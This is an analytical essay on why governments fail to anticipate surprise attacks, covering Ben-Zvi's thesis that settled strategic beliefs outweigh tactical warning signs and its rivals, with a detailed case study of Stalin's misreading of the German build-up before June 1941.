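# Strategic assumptions and tactical indicators in surprise attack

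## What a theory of surprise attack has to explain

A surprise attack is one that finds the defender unprepared because the defender misjudged whether, when, where or how strongly it would come. A large literature on the subject has developed since the Second World War, much of it about a few cases: the German invasion of the Soviet Union and the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor, both in 1941, the Korean War, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. In nearly all of them, the victim had signs of the attack beforehand. In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1982) found the same pattern in Western Europe before the German offensive of 1940 and in three Arab-Israeli wars.

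The German attack on the Netherlands in 1940 is one of the clearest cases of surprise despite warning. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, secretly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date that Hitler set for his attack in the west, from 12 November 1939 to the real one, 10 May 1940, of which he gave a week's notice. Cynthia Grabo, a former American warning analyst, recounts in her article *Strategic Warning* that the Dutch did not even put their forces on alert. They did not lack information, and stupidity is a poor explanation too, since Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times and Oster's earlier dates had all passed quietly. A theory of surprise attack has to explain how a government can have good information, and reasonable people reading it, and still be unready. *Hindsight and Foresight*, by the Israeli political scientist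 Abraham Ben-Zvi (1976), offers one answer based on five wars, that settled beliefs about the enemy outweighed the signs of attack.

### Whether, when, where, how strongly

Defenders are seldom wrong about everything. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months. They correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack their army in Manchuria, and by July they had also worked out that Soviet forces would be ready at any time after 1 August. But when the attack came, around midnight on 8–9 August, the army in Manchuria had no immediate warning.

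A defender can misjudge where an attack will come even when it is right about the rest. By early June 1967 everyone recognised that Israel and Egypt might go to war. Israel's deception plan encouraged the Egyptians to expect any attack in the southern Sinai, and Israel also sent several thousand soldiers on weekend leave to suggest that no attack was imminent. The attacker's strength is the least obvious of the four. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, argues that several Israeli leaders had come to expect war by October 1973 and mainly misjudged what the Arab armies could do. The North Korean attack of June 1950 is at the other extreme, because neither American commanders nor American intelligence, at least in its official publications, had expected it at all. Grabo thinks it is one of the few operations of the century that truly deserve to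 be called surprise attacks.

These questions also differ in difficulty. Contrary to common sense, Grabo found that the evidence often gets worse as the attack approaches. An army has to move its divisions and stores weeks or months ahead, and it can hardly hide them. Once they are in place, only staff conferences, the issue of ammunition and a final order remain, and an outsider can see little of these. She is therefore most confident in judging that the enemy is preparing to attack, less confident in judging that the preparations are complete, still less in forecasting when they will be complete, and least in forecasting the day of the attack.

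The day can also change. Grabo cites figures from Barton Whaley, a student of military deception, on 162 operations for which the attacker had fixed a date. About 44 per cent started late, about 5 per cent started early, and about 51 per cent kept to the schedule. A spy who steals the planned date from the enemy's headquarters therefore has only about an even chance of having the right date.

A defender who correctly expects an attack but gets the date wrong can come to doubt that the attack will happen at all. By 1 August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies had largely finished deploying the forces that were to invade Czechoslovakia, and American analysts were at their most alert. No invasion came, and Moscow and Prague reached a tenuous political agreement. The analysts took the passing of the most likely date as a reason to doubt the attack and began to put less emphasis on the Soviet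 ability to invade, although more troops were still moving into Poland. The invasion began on the night of 20–21 August.

### Beliefs about the enemy and signs from the enemy

A government trying to judge such a danger has a general picture of its opponent, built up over years, and a stream of new reports. It helps to have separate names for what comes from each.

A *strategic assumption* is a settled belief about the conditions under which an opponent would attack. For example, Halvdan Koht, the Norwegian foreign minister in 1940, had watched Germany's conduct in the crises over Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, and expected Hitler to send an ultimatum before using force. A *tactical indicator* is an observed sign that the opponent is preparing an attack, such as troop movements, burned codes or evacuated families. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article for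 American military planners, gives the example of the field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border in February 2022.

An indicator is something observed, and a *tactical assumption* is what the observer concludes from it about the present. The distinction matters because one indicator can support several conclusions. An army may set up field hospitals for an invasion, for a large exercise, or to frighten a neighbour into concessions. In June 1950 American intelligence detected some of the final North Korean movements and took them for exercises.

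An *intention assessment* is a judgement of what the opponent wants to do. Ben-Zvi distinguishes between basic and immediate intentions. A government may consistently believe that its neighbour means to recover a lost province by force one day but will do nothing this autumn. Only the second belief bears on whether to call up the reserves tonight. A *capability assessment* is a judgement of what the opponent is able to do. For example, before 1 June 1967, American intelligence had recorded its judgement that Israel could attack successfully with little or no warning.

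Koht judged Germany's capability correctly but misjudged its intentions. He did not doubt that Germany could attack Norway. Germany had warned him against giving way to Allied pressure over the ore traffic, but he did not read the warnings as ultimata, and without an ultimatum he was not convinced that Germany meant to attack. Ben-Zvi, who takes the case from a study by Johan Jørgen Holst, traces the error to Koht's expectation of an ultimatum.

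An enemy's capability is hard to estimate because it depends on more than the number of its tanks. Ben-Zvi grants that capability is usually considered easier to judge than intention, but lists what this view leaves out: the enemy's motivation and morale, its military doctrine, the quality of its intelligence and communications, and its ability to absorb new weapons and use them well. Aerial photographs don't show these factors. They matter all the more because many strategic assumptions tie intention to capability, in the form "the enemy will not attack until it is able to do such-and-such". Analysts who hold such an assumption will treat an estimate of the enemy's equipment as evidence of its intentions, so an outdated estimate will distort their judgement of both.

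### Collecting, interpreting, acting

Copple follows the strategist Thomas Mahnken in describing the path from an enemy's preparations to a defender's response as a chain. The defender's intelligence service either collects evidence of the preparations or misses it. Analysts interpret the evidence rightly or wrongly. Decision makers then choose whether to act, and if they act, they may choose the right measure or the wrong one. For most purposes these two choices can be treated as one, which leaves three stages: collecting evidence, interpreting it and acting on it.

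The stages are less separate than calling them a chain suggests, because a mistaken assumption can limit which signs are collected as well as distort how they are read. In 1950 the United States was collecting too little intelligence on North Korea, which looks like a failure of the first stage. But according to Grabo, the Americans had not assigned more effort to North Korea because they did not think it would attack.

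At the interpretation stage, people often hope for a sign so clear that it needs no interpreting. Copple describes a meeting where American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a military plan. They argued for more than 90 minutes, rejected one another's definitions, and ended with stronger and more divergent views than before. A government is unlikely to recognise a clear sign in a crisis if its planners cannot agree beforehand on what would count as one.

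Acting is a separate stage because leaders may see the threat, think a response necessary and still end up unprepared. Ben-Zvi complains that most earlier scholars neglected this stage and stopped at the question of how the victim misread the enemy's intentions. Leaders may, for example, be convinced that emergency measures are unnecessary. The warning may also fail to reach them. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treats communication as a separate part of the process, since a warning has to pass through many offices, any of which can delay or stop it. Leaders may also have too little time to act. Grabo remarks that three hours' notice may be of use to a commander in the field, but it gives a cabinet little chance to reach a new decision and carry it out.

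In a 1978 passage quoted in Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts wrote that the people who collect information have seldom made the crucial mistakes, analysts have made them occasionally, and decision makers have made them most often. In his 1982 book, he attributed surprise to political leaders' disbelief rather than to a failure of intelligence services to warn. Disbelief is hard to classify as a failure of interpretation or of action, because a minister who reads a warning and does not believe it has interpreted it, however badly, and his failure to mobilise follows from that. The Dutch government in May 1940 appears to have failed to act, but if it ignored Oster because the earlier dates he gave had passed without an attack, its error was one of interpretation. Assigning a case to one stage or the other requires evidence of what the leaders believed at the time, and their orders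 alone do not provide it.

### Signals, noise and hindsight

All of this depends on knowing what the signs looked like before the attack, which is surprisingly hard to reconstruct. The classic treatment, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), applies the radio distinction between signal and noise to intelligence. A signal is a sign that points to what the enemy is actually about to do, and noise is everything that arrives with it, including reports that are irrelevant, stale or false, and true ones that happen to favour a wrong conclusion. In a passage partly reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), Wohlstetter found that the Americans in 1941 had the relevant materials but lost them among "a plethora of irrelevant ones".

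Nobody can sort signals from noise with confidence until the attack has come. Wohlstetter wrote that beforehand a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings", a phrase the 9/11 Commission used in its own report, in *Foresight-and Hindsight*. She found that some of the messages later readers took for unmistakable warnings of an air raid on Hawaii were ambiguous in December 1941, and that a few were even inconsistent with such a raid. There was also good evidence for the wrong interpretations, which only the attack showed to be wrong.

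For at least a year before the Korean War, American intelligence received about one report a month giving a date on which North Korea would attack. The report for June 1950 was right, but the others were all false, and all of them, including this one, were of uncertain reliability. It looks like a precise warning that somebody ignored only when a historian reads it apart from the others. Grabo, who is generally severe on complacent analysts, concedes that there was no reason to give it more weight than the rest. She adds that North Korea or the Soviet Union may have planted most of the reports.

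The 9/11 Commission wrote of the "benefit and the handicap of hindsight", and the handicap also affects which cases people study. Cases become famous when an attack comes and the defender is not ready. Ikani points out that intelligence successes are less visible and often stay secret, and that a warning that leads the defender to deter an attack will later look like a false alarm. A list of surprise attacks therefore omits the times when the defender held the same belief about the same enemy and was right, so the list by itself is not enough to show that the belief was unreasonable. Ikani also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who objected that people judge a warning process by its outcome and forget that an analyst may be right for bad reasons or wrong for good ones.

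If Grabo is right that an attacker can rarely conceal its main deployments, then noise explains fairly well why a government missed the date or place of an attack, but much less well why it watched the divisions assemble and concluded that they would not attack. Explaining that conclusion requires looking at what the government already believed about its opponent. The only fair evidence to use is what the government had at the time, including the misleading reports.

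## Ben-Zvi's 1976 argument and its rivals

Ben-Zvi published *Hindsight and Foresight* in the journal *World Politics* in April 1976. He compared five occasions when intelligence estimates failed: the German invasion of the Soviet Union and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, the border war between China and India in October 1962, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. In each case, he looked at two kinds of belief inside the victim's government.

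Ben-Zvi distinguished two kinds of assumption. "Strategic assumptions of possibilities" could be implicit or explicit. "Tactical assumptions of actualities" concerned what had already become real "in the eyes of the observing state" or was about to. He found that in every case, when the two conflicted, the strategic assumptions prevailed and nobody reassessed the situation.

According to Ben-Zvi, the governments he studied did not re-examine their beliefs at all. This is the most damning part of his finding, because a government that re-examines a belief and wrongly decides to keep it has made an error of judgement that anyone might make.

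### How a belief can outweigh the signs

Richards Heuer wrote a series of articles for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 and later republished them as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). His chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* summarises Ben-Zvi's study but replaces the term "tactical assumptions" with "tactical indicators".

The change affects which cases count as conflicts. Suppose an officer who believes the enemy will not attack sees bridging equipment arrive at a river and concludes that the enemy is holding an exercise. He faces no conflict under Ben-Zvi's definition, because his tactical assumption of peace agrees with his general belief. Under Heuer's definition, the equipment is an indicator of war that conflicts with that belief, and the officer has already resolved the conflict in favor of the belief.

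A settled belief can affect how a government handles a sign of attack at two points. It can shape how people read the sign, so that nobody concludes an attack is coming, or it can lead officials to overrule someone who has reached that conclusion. Overruling is easier for a historian to prove, because the person overruled often leaves a memorandum or remembers the argument. Where everyone read the sign the same way, the historian has to show that someone without the belief would have read it differently. Both can happen in one government at once, with a commander at the border who thinks war is coming and a minister who doesn't. Ben-Zvi's phrase "the observing state" makes this easy to forget, because it describes a government as a single observer.

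A government that believes the enemy will attack only under a certain condition also needs to judge whether the condition is met at present. When signs of an attack appear, it then has three statements in front of it that cannot all be true:

- the enemy will attack only if a certain condition is met;
- the condition is not met;
- the enemy is about to attack.

A government has to give up at least one of the three beliefs. In Ben-Zvi's five cases, the governments gave up the last one, which rested on the newest evidence, and kept the other two.

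The condition in a strategic assumption is often about military strength. Heuer's example is the American belief in 1941 that Japan wanted to avoid war at all costs because it recognised that the United States was stronger. Ben-Zvi thought such reasoning left out motive. American policy makers in 1941 focused mainly on the two countries' military capabilities and missed Japan's readiness to take extreme risks. In 1950 Washington ignored the fact that China cared more about keeping American troops out of North Korea than American leaders cared about occupying it. In 1973 Israeli policy makers underestimated how far frustration would push the Arab states to take risks.

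In these examples the rule was wrong, because the opponent was willing to attack from weakness. But a government can also have the right rule and misjudge whether its condition has been met, for instance by relying on a year-old estimate of the enemy's forces when the enemy has since acquired the missing weapon. Correcting the first error requires rethinking the enemy's motives, while correcting the second requires a new estimate of its forces, so a government that does only one can still be wrong.

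The same pattern appears in intelligence work unrelated to surprise attack. In 1977 American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. *Keeping an Open Mind* recounts that many officials, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss it because South Africa had no enemy against which a nuclear weapon would be useful. Heuer also applies Ben-Zvi's distinction to India's nuclear test of 1998. Experts had assumed that fear of American sanctions would stop the new Indian government from testing, and they failed to warn of the test despite reports of preparations.

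Ben-Zvi's finding does not explain why nobody reassesses. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew some reasons from experimental psychology. Intelligence arrives in small pieces, and a single piece may not be enough to change an analyst's mind, so analysts fit each one into the picture they already have. They also start early, when the evidence is vaguest. In experiments by Bruner and Potter, people who first saw a blurred image found it harder to recognise even after it became clearer. Once analysts have committed themselves in writing, they and their organisation also have an interest in the original diagnosis. An American review of the intelligence community's own performance before the October 1973 war similarly found that analysts, by their own accounts, had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not reviewed the accumulated evidence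 as a whole.

These reasons are plausible, but they don't prove that the mechanism was at work in any particular war. Heuer took most of his evidence from laboratory experiments, though he also repeated several of them informally with intelligence analysts and got the same results. He concedes that it is hard to show that one of these tendencies was the main cause of a given historical misjudgement.

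Ben-Zvi concluded that decision makers should give tactical indicators more weight. Heuer argues that, at a minimum, indicators that contradict a strategic assumption should put the intelligence services on higher alert. This is a modest demand, because a government can meet it by re-examining the assumption without mobilising. Heuer suggests asking what could make the assumption out of date, and how one would know that this has not already happened. An analyst who cannot think of anything that would change his mind may no longer be able to see evidence against his view.

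### Four combinations

A government's settled belief can point to war or to peace, and so can the conclusion it draws from the latest signs, which gives four combinations.

| Strategic assumption points to | Tactical assumption points to | What the thesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| War | War | The government sees an immediate threat and takes precautions |
| Peace | War | The government keeps its belief without re-examining it, and is unready if the attack comes |
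| Peace | Peace | The government stays off its guard, with no conflict to resolve |
| War | Peace | The government keeps its belief and stays on alert, perhaps for nothing |

Ben-Zvi's findings, as Heuer reports them, cover only the two rows in which the signs pointed to war. The predictions in the other two rows are inferences from Ben-Zvi's thesis.

Ben-Zvi found that governments took appropriate precautions when belief and signs both pointed to war. Since all five of his cases are failures, this evidence presumably comes from particular weeks or places where the defender was alert. The combination is useful as a control because, if a government expects war and sees it coming but still fails to act, something other than a mistaken belief is holding it back, such as the cost of mobilising or the fear of provoking the enemy.

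The crucial test of the thesis is a case in which a government believes in peace but sees signs of war. A clear counter-example would be a government that had long ruled out an attack, saw the preparations, dropped its belief and called up its reserves in time. A list of five intelligence failures cannot include such a case. Chan (1979) warned in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* that retrospective case studies of failed warning are biased in important ways.

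When strategic assumptions and tactical indicators both point to peace, they don't conflict, and an attack that comes anyway is weak evidence for or against Ben-Zvi's thesis. The North Korean attack of June 1950 comes close to this case, since the Americans interpreted the troop movements they detected as exercises. Ben-Zvi's list leaves out the June attack but includes China's entry into the war later that year. Under Heuer's wording, though, June 1950 could count as a conflict because the movements were indicators of an attack. Anyone who applies the thesis has to choose a definition before looking at the case, or they can make nearly every surprise fit it.

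The remaining combination, a belief in war and signs of peace, gets the least attention but would be the most informative. Mobilising is expensive and frightening, so leaders may keep believing in peace because they want it to be true. The political scientist Robert Jervis calls such errors motivated biases, as opposed to purely cognitive ones. If governments ignore contrary signs only when their belief is comforting, wishful thinking explains the five cases better than Ben-Zvi's argument does. If they also keep expecting war through months of quiet, settled beliefs are probably hard to change whether governments expect war or peace.

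American analysts relaxed in August 1968, shortly before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because much of their earlier alertness may have come from watching the deployments. If so, it was closer to a tactical assumption than to a settled belief.

### Noise, deception and provocation

In *The Study of Surprise Attacks* (1979), Ben-Zvi divided the existing explanations of surprise into two classes, cognitive-perceptual and analytic-revisionist. In the first, leaders misread the danger because of how people perceive and interpret information. In the second, leaders see the danger accurately, weigh costs and benefits, and choose what follows. He put Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* and Barton Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) in the first class, where his own 1976 argument also belongs. Wohlstetter, Whaley and Ben-Zvi agree that the victims misread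 the danger but differ over what misled them.

Wohlstetter attributed surprise to noise, and she traced its possibility to "uncertainties so basic that they are not likely to be eliminated". Thomas Schelling drew the same lesson in his foreword to her book. In excerpts reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he called American unreadiness in 1941 "a supremely ordinary blunder" by "a remarkably well-informed government".

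If noise is the main cause, some analysts should warn too much and others too little, they should disagree about the date and the target, and their judgement should improve as the signs become clearer. If a settled belief is the cause, their mistakes should tend in one direction, and more or better evidence should make little difference. The most telling case is therefore a clear warning from a source the government trusted. The two causes can also work together because, as Heuer points out, the more ambiguous the evidence is, the more people see what they expect to see.

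The attackers' record could support explaining surprise by general causes rather than particular beliefs. A 2024 paper from the Israeli research institute INSS claims that every twentieth-century state that decided to go ahead with a surprise attack at the start of a war achieved surprise. It raises the question of whether bias and closed minds are enough to explain this record. If defenders with many different beliefs all fail, no single kind of belief can fully explain the failures. One reply is that attackers wait until the defender is off guard, so the record leaves out defenders who stayed alert. The INSS paper gives this reply little weight, arguing that an unbroken run of successes would still be astonishing. The run would be less astonishing if attackers are good at judging when their opponent is unready, and they have every reason to try.

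Whaley attributed surprise mainly to deception by the enemy. Writing about the German invasion of 1941, he argued that Moscow had received a confusing mass of reports and also a false explanation of the build-up, supplied by German deception. This kind of deception is meant to make the victim confident in the wrong explanation, whereas noise leaves the victim unsure.

This explanation overlaps with Ben-Zvi's more than it first appears to. Heuer writes that an attacker planning a deception can either try to change the defender's expectations and then strike where and when the defender had expected, or reinforce those expectations and strike somewhere else. Reinforcing is far easier, and Heuer finds that deceptions of this kind seldom fail. His most extreme example is from the Second World War, when British intelligence controlled several German agents. The British tried to discredit one of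 them so that the Germans would trust the others more, but however blatantly the agent behaved, the Germans refused to believe that he was no longer loyal. This suggests that deceptions credited to a clever enemy can succeed largely because of the defender's own conviction.

A historian needs dates to tell whether deception or settled belief misled the victim. Deception is the better explanation if the belief appeared only after planted reports arrived, but if the victim already held the belief, the deceiver at most protected it. Heuer advises a deceiver who must change the target's mind to begin with strong, obvious evidence and quickly follow it with more, so an abrupt change of view after a few striking reports would also suggest deception. He also warns that people tend to overestimate how common deception is, because historians and the public remember the successful cases and ignore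 operations that managed without it.

According to the provocation theory, the attack did not surprise the victim's leaders. In Ben-Zvi's account of this literature, they deliberately provoked it because they expected to gain more from the war than they would lose. Charles Beard and Charles Tansill argued this about Roosevelt and Pearl Harbor, I. F. Stone and later Joyce and Gabriel Kolko about Korea, and Zvi Klein about Israel in 1973. Klein held that Israel wanted another complete victory that would prolong its control of the occupied territories.

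Ben-Zvi objected in 1995, as he had in 1979, that such theories greatly overestimate how well people can plan and manipulate events, and ignore the political and psychological limits on leaders. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it can't disprove a particular theory, since some leaders do carry out elaborate schemes. His more specific objections are stronger. He found no evidence for Klein's claim. On Pearl Harbor, he pointed out in 1979 that Japan had its own aims in 1940 and 1941: to expand southwards towards Indochina, Thailand and the Dutch East Indies, to end the war in China on its own terms, and to isolate the United States. These aims could have brought Japan into conflict with the United States without any American plan to provoke it.

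If leaders had provoked an attack, their private papers should show that they expected it, and perhaps that they deliberately held back warnings or left forces exposed. Expecting an attack does not prove provocation, since leaders may expect an attack but underestimate its strength, as Ben-Zvi later argued Israel's leaders did in 1973.

By 1995, Ben-Zvi thought that some work in the cognitive class underestimated governments' ability to set aside a fixed belief and respond to events. His 1976 finding that the belief prevailed every time is open to the same criticism.

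### Four questions to ask of each case

To count a war as support for the 1976 thesis, a historian needs a yes to each of four questions:

1. Did the people deciding hold the strategic assumption before the signs appeared?
2. Did signs that contradicted it reach them?
3. Did they fail to revise it?
4. Would revising it have changed what they did?

The evidence for the belief has to date from before the crisis, in estimates, speeches, war plans or army deployments. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the historian infers a fixed belief from the failure to prepare and then uses that belief to explain the failure. Early evidence also helps show whether the enemy created the belief or merely exploited it.

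The second question is what particular people saw. We can't infer that a president was stubborn from an intercepted message that stayed on a translator's desk. Even when a report did reach the president, we have to ask what other material arrived that morning, and whether the report contradicted the president's belief or only fitted badly with it.

Revision is a matter of degree. Leaders may order a few precautions while their opinion stays the same, or move from thinking an attack impossible to thinking it unlikely. Ben-Zvi claims that they never reopened the question. If the records show that they reopened it, argued about it and kept the belief, they may still have been wrong, but the case does not fit his finding. If they had already abandoned the belief and expected the attack, their unreadiness needs another explanation.

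The last question is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen. A government may lack the time or the troops to do anything useful, or it may expect an attack but decide to wait so that the world can see who fired first. In either case a better estimate would have changed little. Existing mobilisation plans give some idea of what the government would have ordered. The same leaders' actions on another front or in an earlier crisis, when they did believe an attack was coming, are better evidence.

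## The German invasion of the Soviet Union, June 1941

Early on 22 June 1941, about three million German soldiers, with half a million more from allied countries, attacked the Soviet Union along a front of nearly 2,000 miles. The Germans called the operation Barbarossa. They caught thousands of Soviet aircraft on the ground and encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and the Soviet Union had been sending Germany grain and oil in exchange for machine tools and weapons.

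In one respect this is the simplest of Ben-Zvi's five cases, because only Joseph Stalin could order the Soviet army to prepare for war. Bar-Joseph (2018), in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts*, even says that the Soviet Union had no other decision makers in 1941. However, Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, a review of the book of that name by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, suspects that historians may never settle what Stalin believed, because they have to infer it from records of what he said and did.

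Stalin saw Germany as a threat. According to his biographer Kotkin (2017), in *When Stalin Faced Hitler*, he was asking himself only whether he could avoid war in 1941. He needed to avoid it that year, and two beliefs about Hitler led him to expect that he would.

### Two beliefs about Hitler

Stalin believed that Germany would not open a second front while Britain fought on, because it had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts and he thought its leaders understood this. Germany was also short of supplies, and an invasion would put its Soviet deliveries at risk. Stalin also relied on the strength of the Red Army, which had 5.37 million men and, on Kotkin's figures, three to four times as many tanks and fighter planes as Germany. He made sure the Germans knew about it by arranging for them to visit Soviet aircraft and tank factories. *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues,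 2019), a discussion of Kotkin's biography of Stalin, quotes Stalin as maintaining in February 1941 that the country could stay neutral because it had "a mighty army".

These were plausible reasons, and Stalin held them before most of the warnings arrived. Their weak point was the assumption that attacking the Soviet Union would leave Germany fighting on two fronts. Britain had no army on the continent in 1941 and was in no position to land one, so Germany could attack in the east without fighting a land war in the west.

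The two-front belief held that Germany would attack only when Britain was out of the war. Anyone who saw signs of an attack could keep this belief by supposing that Britain was about to make peace. On 2 June Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, gave Stalin a very detailed description of the German deployments and then concluded that a German attack, if it came, would probably follow an agreement between Germany and Britain (Anderson, 2000, reviewing Gabriel Gorodetsky's archival study *Grand Delusion*). This reasoning made signs of Anglo-German talks seem as important as troop movements at the border. In mid-May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, had flown alone to Britain on a peace mission of his own, and British intelligence used the flight to keep the Soviets guessing about whether negotiations were under way.

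Stalin also believed that Hitler would make demands before he attacked. Halvdan Koht had expected the same because of Germany's earlier conduct. Stalin evidently thought that Hitler would ask for Ukraine, the Caucasian oil fields, and free passage for German troops on their way to fight the British in the Near East and India. If Hitler could get land and oil by threats, he had no obvious need to fight for them. British intelligence interpreted the German deployment in the same way, and Gorodetsky writes that neither it nor Churchill fully grasped how likely a German-Soviet war was until the end of May. But Germany had already broken this pattern in April 1940, when it attacked Norway while Koht was still waiting for an ultimatum.

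An ultimatum would also have given Stalin time. He might have accepted tolerable demands, but he more probably meant to prolong the talks until it was too late in the year to invade. He assumed that if fighting broke out anyway, the Germans would need at least two more weeks to mobilise their main force, and many Soviet officers shared this assumption. Cynthia Roberts, another contributor to the roundtable, suggests that the long preparations for the Soviet campaign against Japan at Khalkhin Gol in 1939 may have strengthened a view in the General Staff that wars between strong states do not start with the main forces. So when agents in Berlin reported that the German army had completed its preparations, Stalin did not realise that the whole army would attack on the first day.

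### Eighty-four warnings

Stine (1974), in a review of *Codeword Barbarossa*, reports that Barton Whaley listed 84 separate warnings believed to have reached Soviet intelligence. Steury mentions a count of 87. Both totals count reports that reached an organisation, whether or not Stalin read them, and do not separate right dates from wrong ones. According to Kotkin, by 21 June intelligence reports had named 14 specific days for the attack that had already passed, and the only predictions left were "June 22–25" and "June 21 or 22".

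The historian Kirill Anderson, interviewed in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, says that the many warnings Stalin received just before June all gave different days. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, also acknowledges that the reports were inconsistent. But Greenspan repeats a claim that Soviet intelligence named the exact date, or nearly, 47 times in the last ten days before the invasion. Both accounts can be true if the accurate dates arrived at the end, when the wrong ones had already made Stalin sceptical. Oster's warnings to the Dutch had lost credibility in the same way. Stalin also had reason to feel relieved whenever a date passed, because the season in which Germany could invade was running out.

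Steury adds that Murphy treats too many reports as warnings. German troop movements in July 1940 were not necessarily related to an attack on the Soviet Union, nor was Hitler's trip to inspect two battleships on the Baltic in May 1941.

The best reports came early, from agents. Gorodetsky dates the first precise ones to December 1940, about two weeks after Hitler signed the directive for Barbarossa. Early in 1941 a source in Berlin reported that Germany had definitely decided on war with Russia that year. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo with access to the German ambassador's papers, sent Moscow a microfilmed telegram on 5 March that put the attack in mid-June. The news site Global Village Space, a weak authority for exact dates, says he reported on 15 May that the invasion would begin between 20 and 22 June, on 19 May that 150 divisions would take part, and later that Germany would attack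 without an ultimatum or a declaration of war. If he did send that last report, it contradicted what Stalin expected. Stalin knew of Sorge's work and ridiculed him. Some other reports were weakened before they reached Stalin. Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, later admitted to distorting intelligence out of fear, the kind of deliberate act that *Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure* (Levy and Bar-Joseph, 2009) examines.

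Churchill sent Stalin a warning in April, and Roosevelt also tried to alert him. Stalin attributed these messages to British and American eagerness to see Germany and the Soviet Union at war. He was right that they were eager for this. *Review Grand Delusion* (2013) also lists three older grievances he had against Britain: it had refused him a defence pact, supported Finland when he attacked it, and planned to bomb the oil fields at Baku. But a source with an interest in being believed may still have good evidence. Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, had information from British intercepts of secret German military messages, yet he still reported that he thought an attack "unlikely".

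The Germans could not hide the army itself. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives 34 divisions in the east in early March, 59 by 23 April and 100 by 5 June. German aircraft flew hundreds of reconnaissance missions over Soviet territory, and Stalin ordered his forces not to shoot them down. He believed the flights would show the Germans how strong the Red Army was and that it was not about to attack.

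Soviet military intelligence also gave Stalin a badly wrong count of the German divisions. It estimated that 120 to 122 of Germany's 285 divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain, but around 200 faced the Soviet Union. An even split would be expected if Germany were still occupied with Britain, so this mistaken assessment of capability made the belief that Germany would avoid a two-front war look sounder than it was.

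On 21 June German embassy staff were leaving Moscow with their paintings, rugs and silver. The Soviet ambassador in Berlin, after months of hesitation, reported that an invasion was imminent. Stalin remarked that the ambassador was "not such a smart fellow", apparently having decided that the Germans had fed him false information. At seven in the evening Gerhard Kegel, a Soviet spy in the German embassy, slipped out to report that everyone there expected war that night, and a courier took the news to Stalin an hour later. Then General Georgy Zhukov, chief of the General Staff, telephoned to say that a German soldier had crossed the border and was warning of an attack within hours. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict.

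### The build-up as blackmail

Stalin could not overlook an army of this size on his border, but the belief that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking explained why it was there. A government that wants to extort territory has to make its threat credible, so it will bring up divisions and let rumours of war spread, much as it would if it planned to invade. Stalin could therefore interpret each new German division that spring as added pressure before negotiations, and the army's growth as a sign that the demands were getting closer.

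German disinformation encouraged Stalin by supplying Soviet agents with a stream of reports about what Germany would demand once its forces were in place. Kotkin writes that even Stalin's best intelligence therefore contained warnings of both war and blackmail, and if Hitler meant to blackmail him, there might be no war. This partly answers Bar-Joseph, who asks what kind of person would believe that hundreds of proven spies had suddenly become tools of British deception. Stalin did not have to believe this of all of them, because he could accept much of what they sent and rely on the reports of German demands.

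Whether Germany made demands was one sign that could have distinguished blackmail from invasion, because a blackmailer has to say what he wants. By the middle of June, Germany had made no demands and was turning down chances to make them. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked to visit Berlin, and on 18 June Joseph Goebbels noted in his diary that the Germans had fobbed him off. At half past nine on the evening of 21 June, Molotov asked the German ambassador in Moscow why Germany was dissatisfied. The ambassador said he could not answer because Berlin told him nothing. But Stalin's belief that Germany was planning blackmail did not include a date by which the demands had to arrive, so their absence never proved it wrong.

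The Red Army was still reorganising after its poor showing against Finland, and Weapons and Warfare argues that Stalin needed the ultimatum to be real because he had so little confidence in how his army would do against Germany's. Such wishful thinking may help to explain why he still mistook the build-up for pressure in June, after the British had begun to change their minds. It is not needed to explain the original mistake, because British analysts made it too, although Britain had no reason to hope for a peaceful bargain between Hitler and Stalin.

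### What Stalin did order

Stalin's record is more mixed than Ben-Zvi's finding of no reassessment suggests. He allowed the army to move forces secretly from the interior to the western border, where it had around 170 divisions by June. According to Anderson's summary of Gorodetsky, Stalin recognised the scale of the threat late and started to prepare for the worst, while still hoping to avoid war by appeasement.

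These deployments do not prove that Stalin had reopened the question. A large army on the border would also have strengthened his position in the talks he expected, and Gorodetsky describes the Soviet frontier plan of 1941 as a demonstration of force. A former Soviet officer writing under the name Viktor Suvorov interpreted the same deployments as preparation for a Soviet attack on Germany. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, accepts Gorodetsky's finding that Stalin firmly ruled out striking first. Stalin would not let the troops take up combat positions, and he kept Soviet planes at least six miles from the border.

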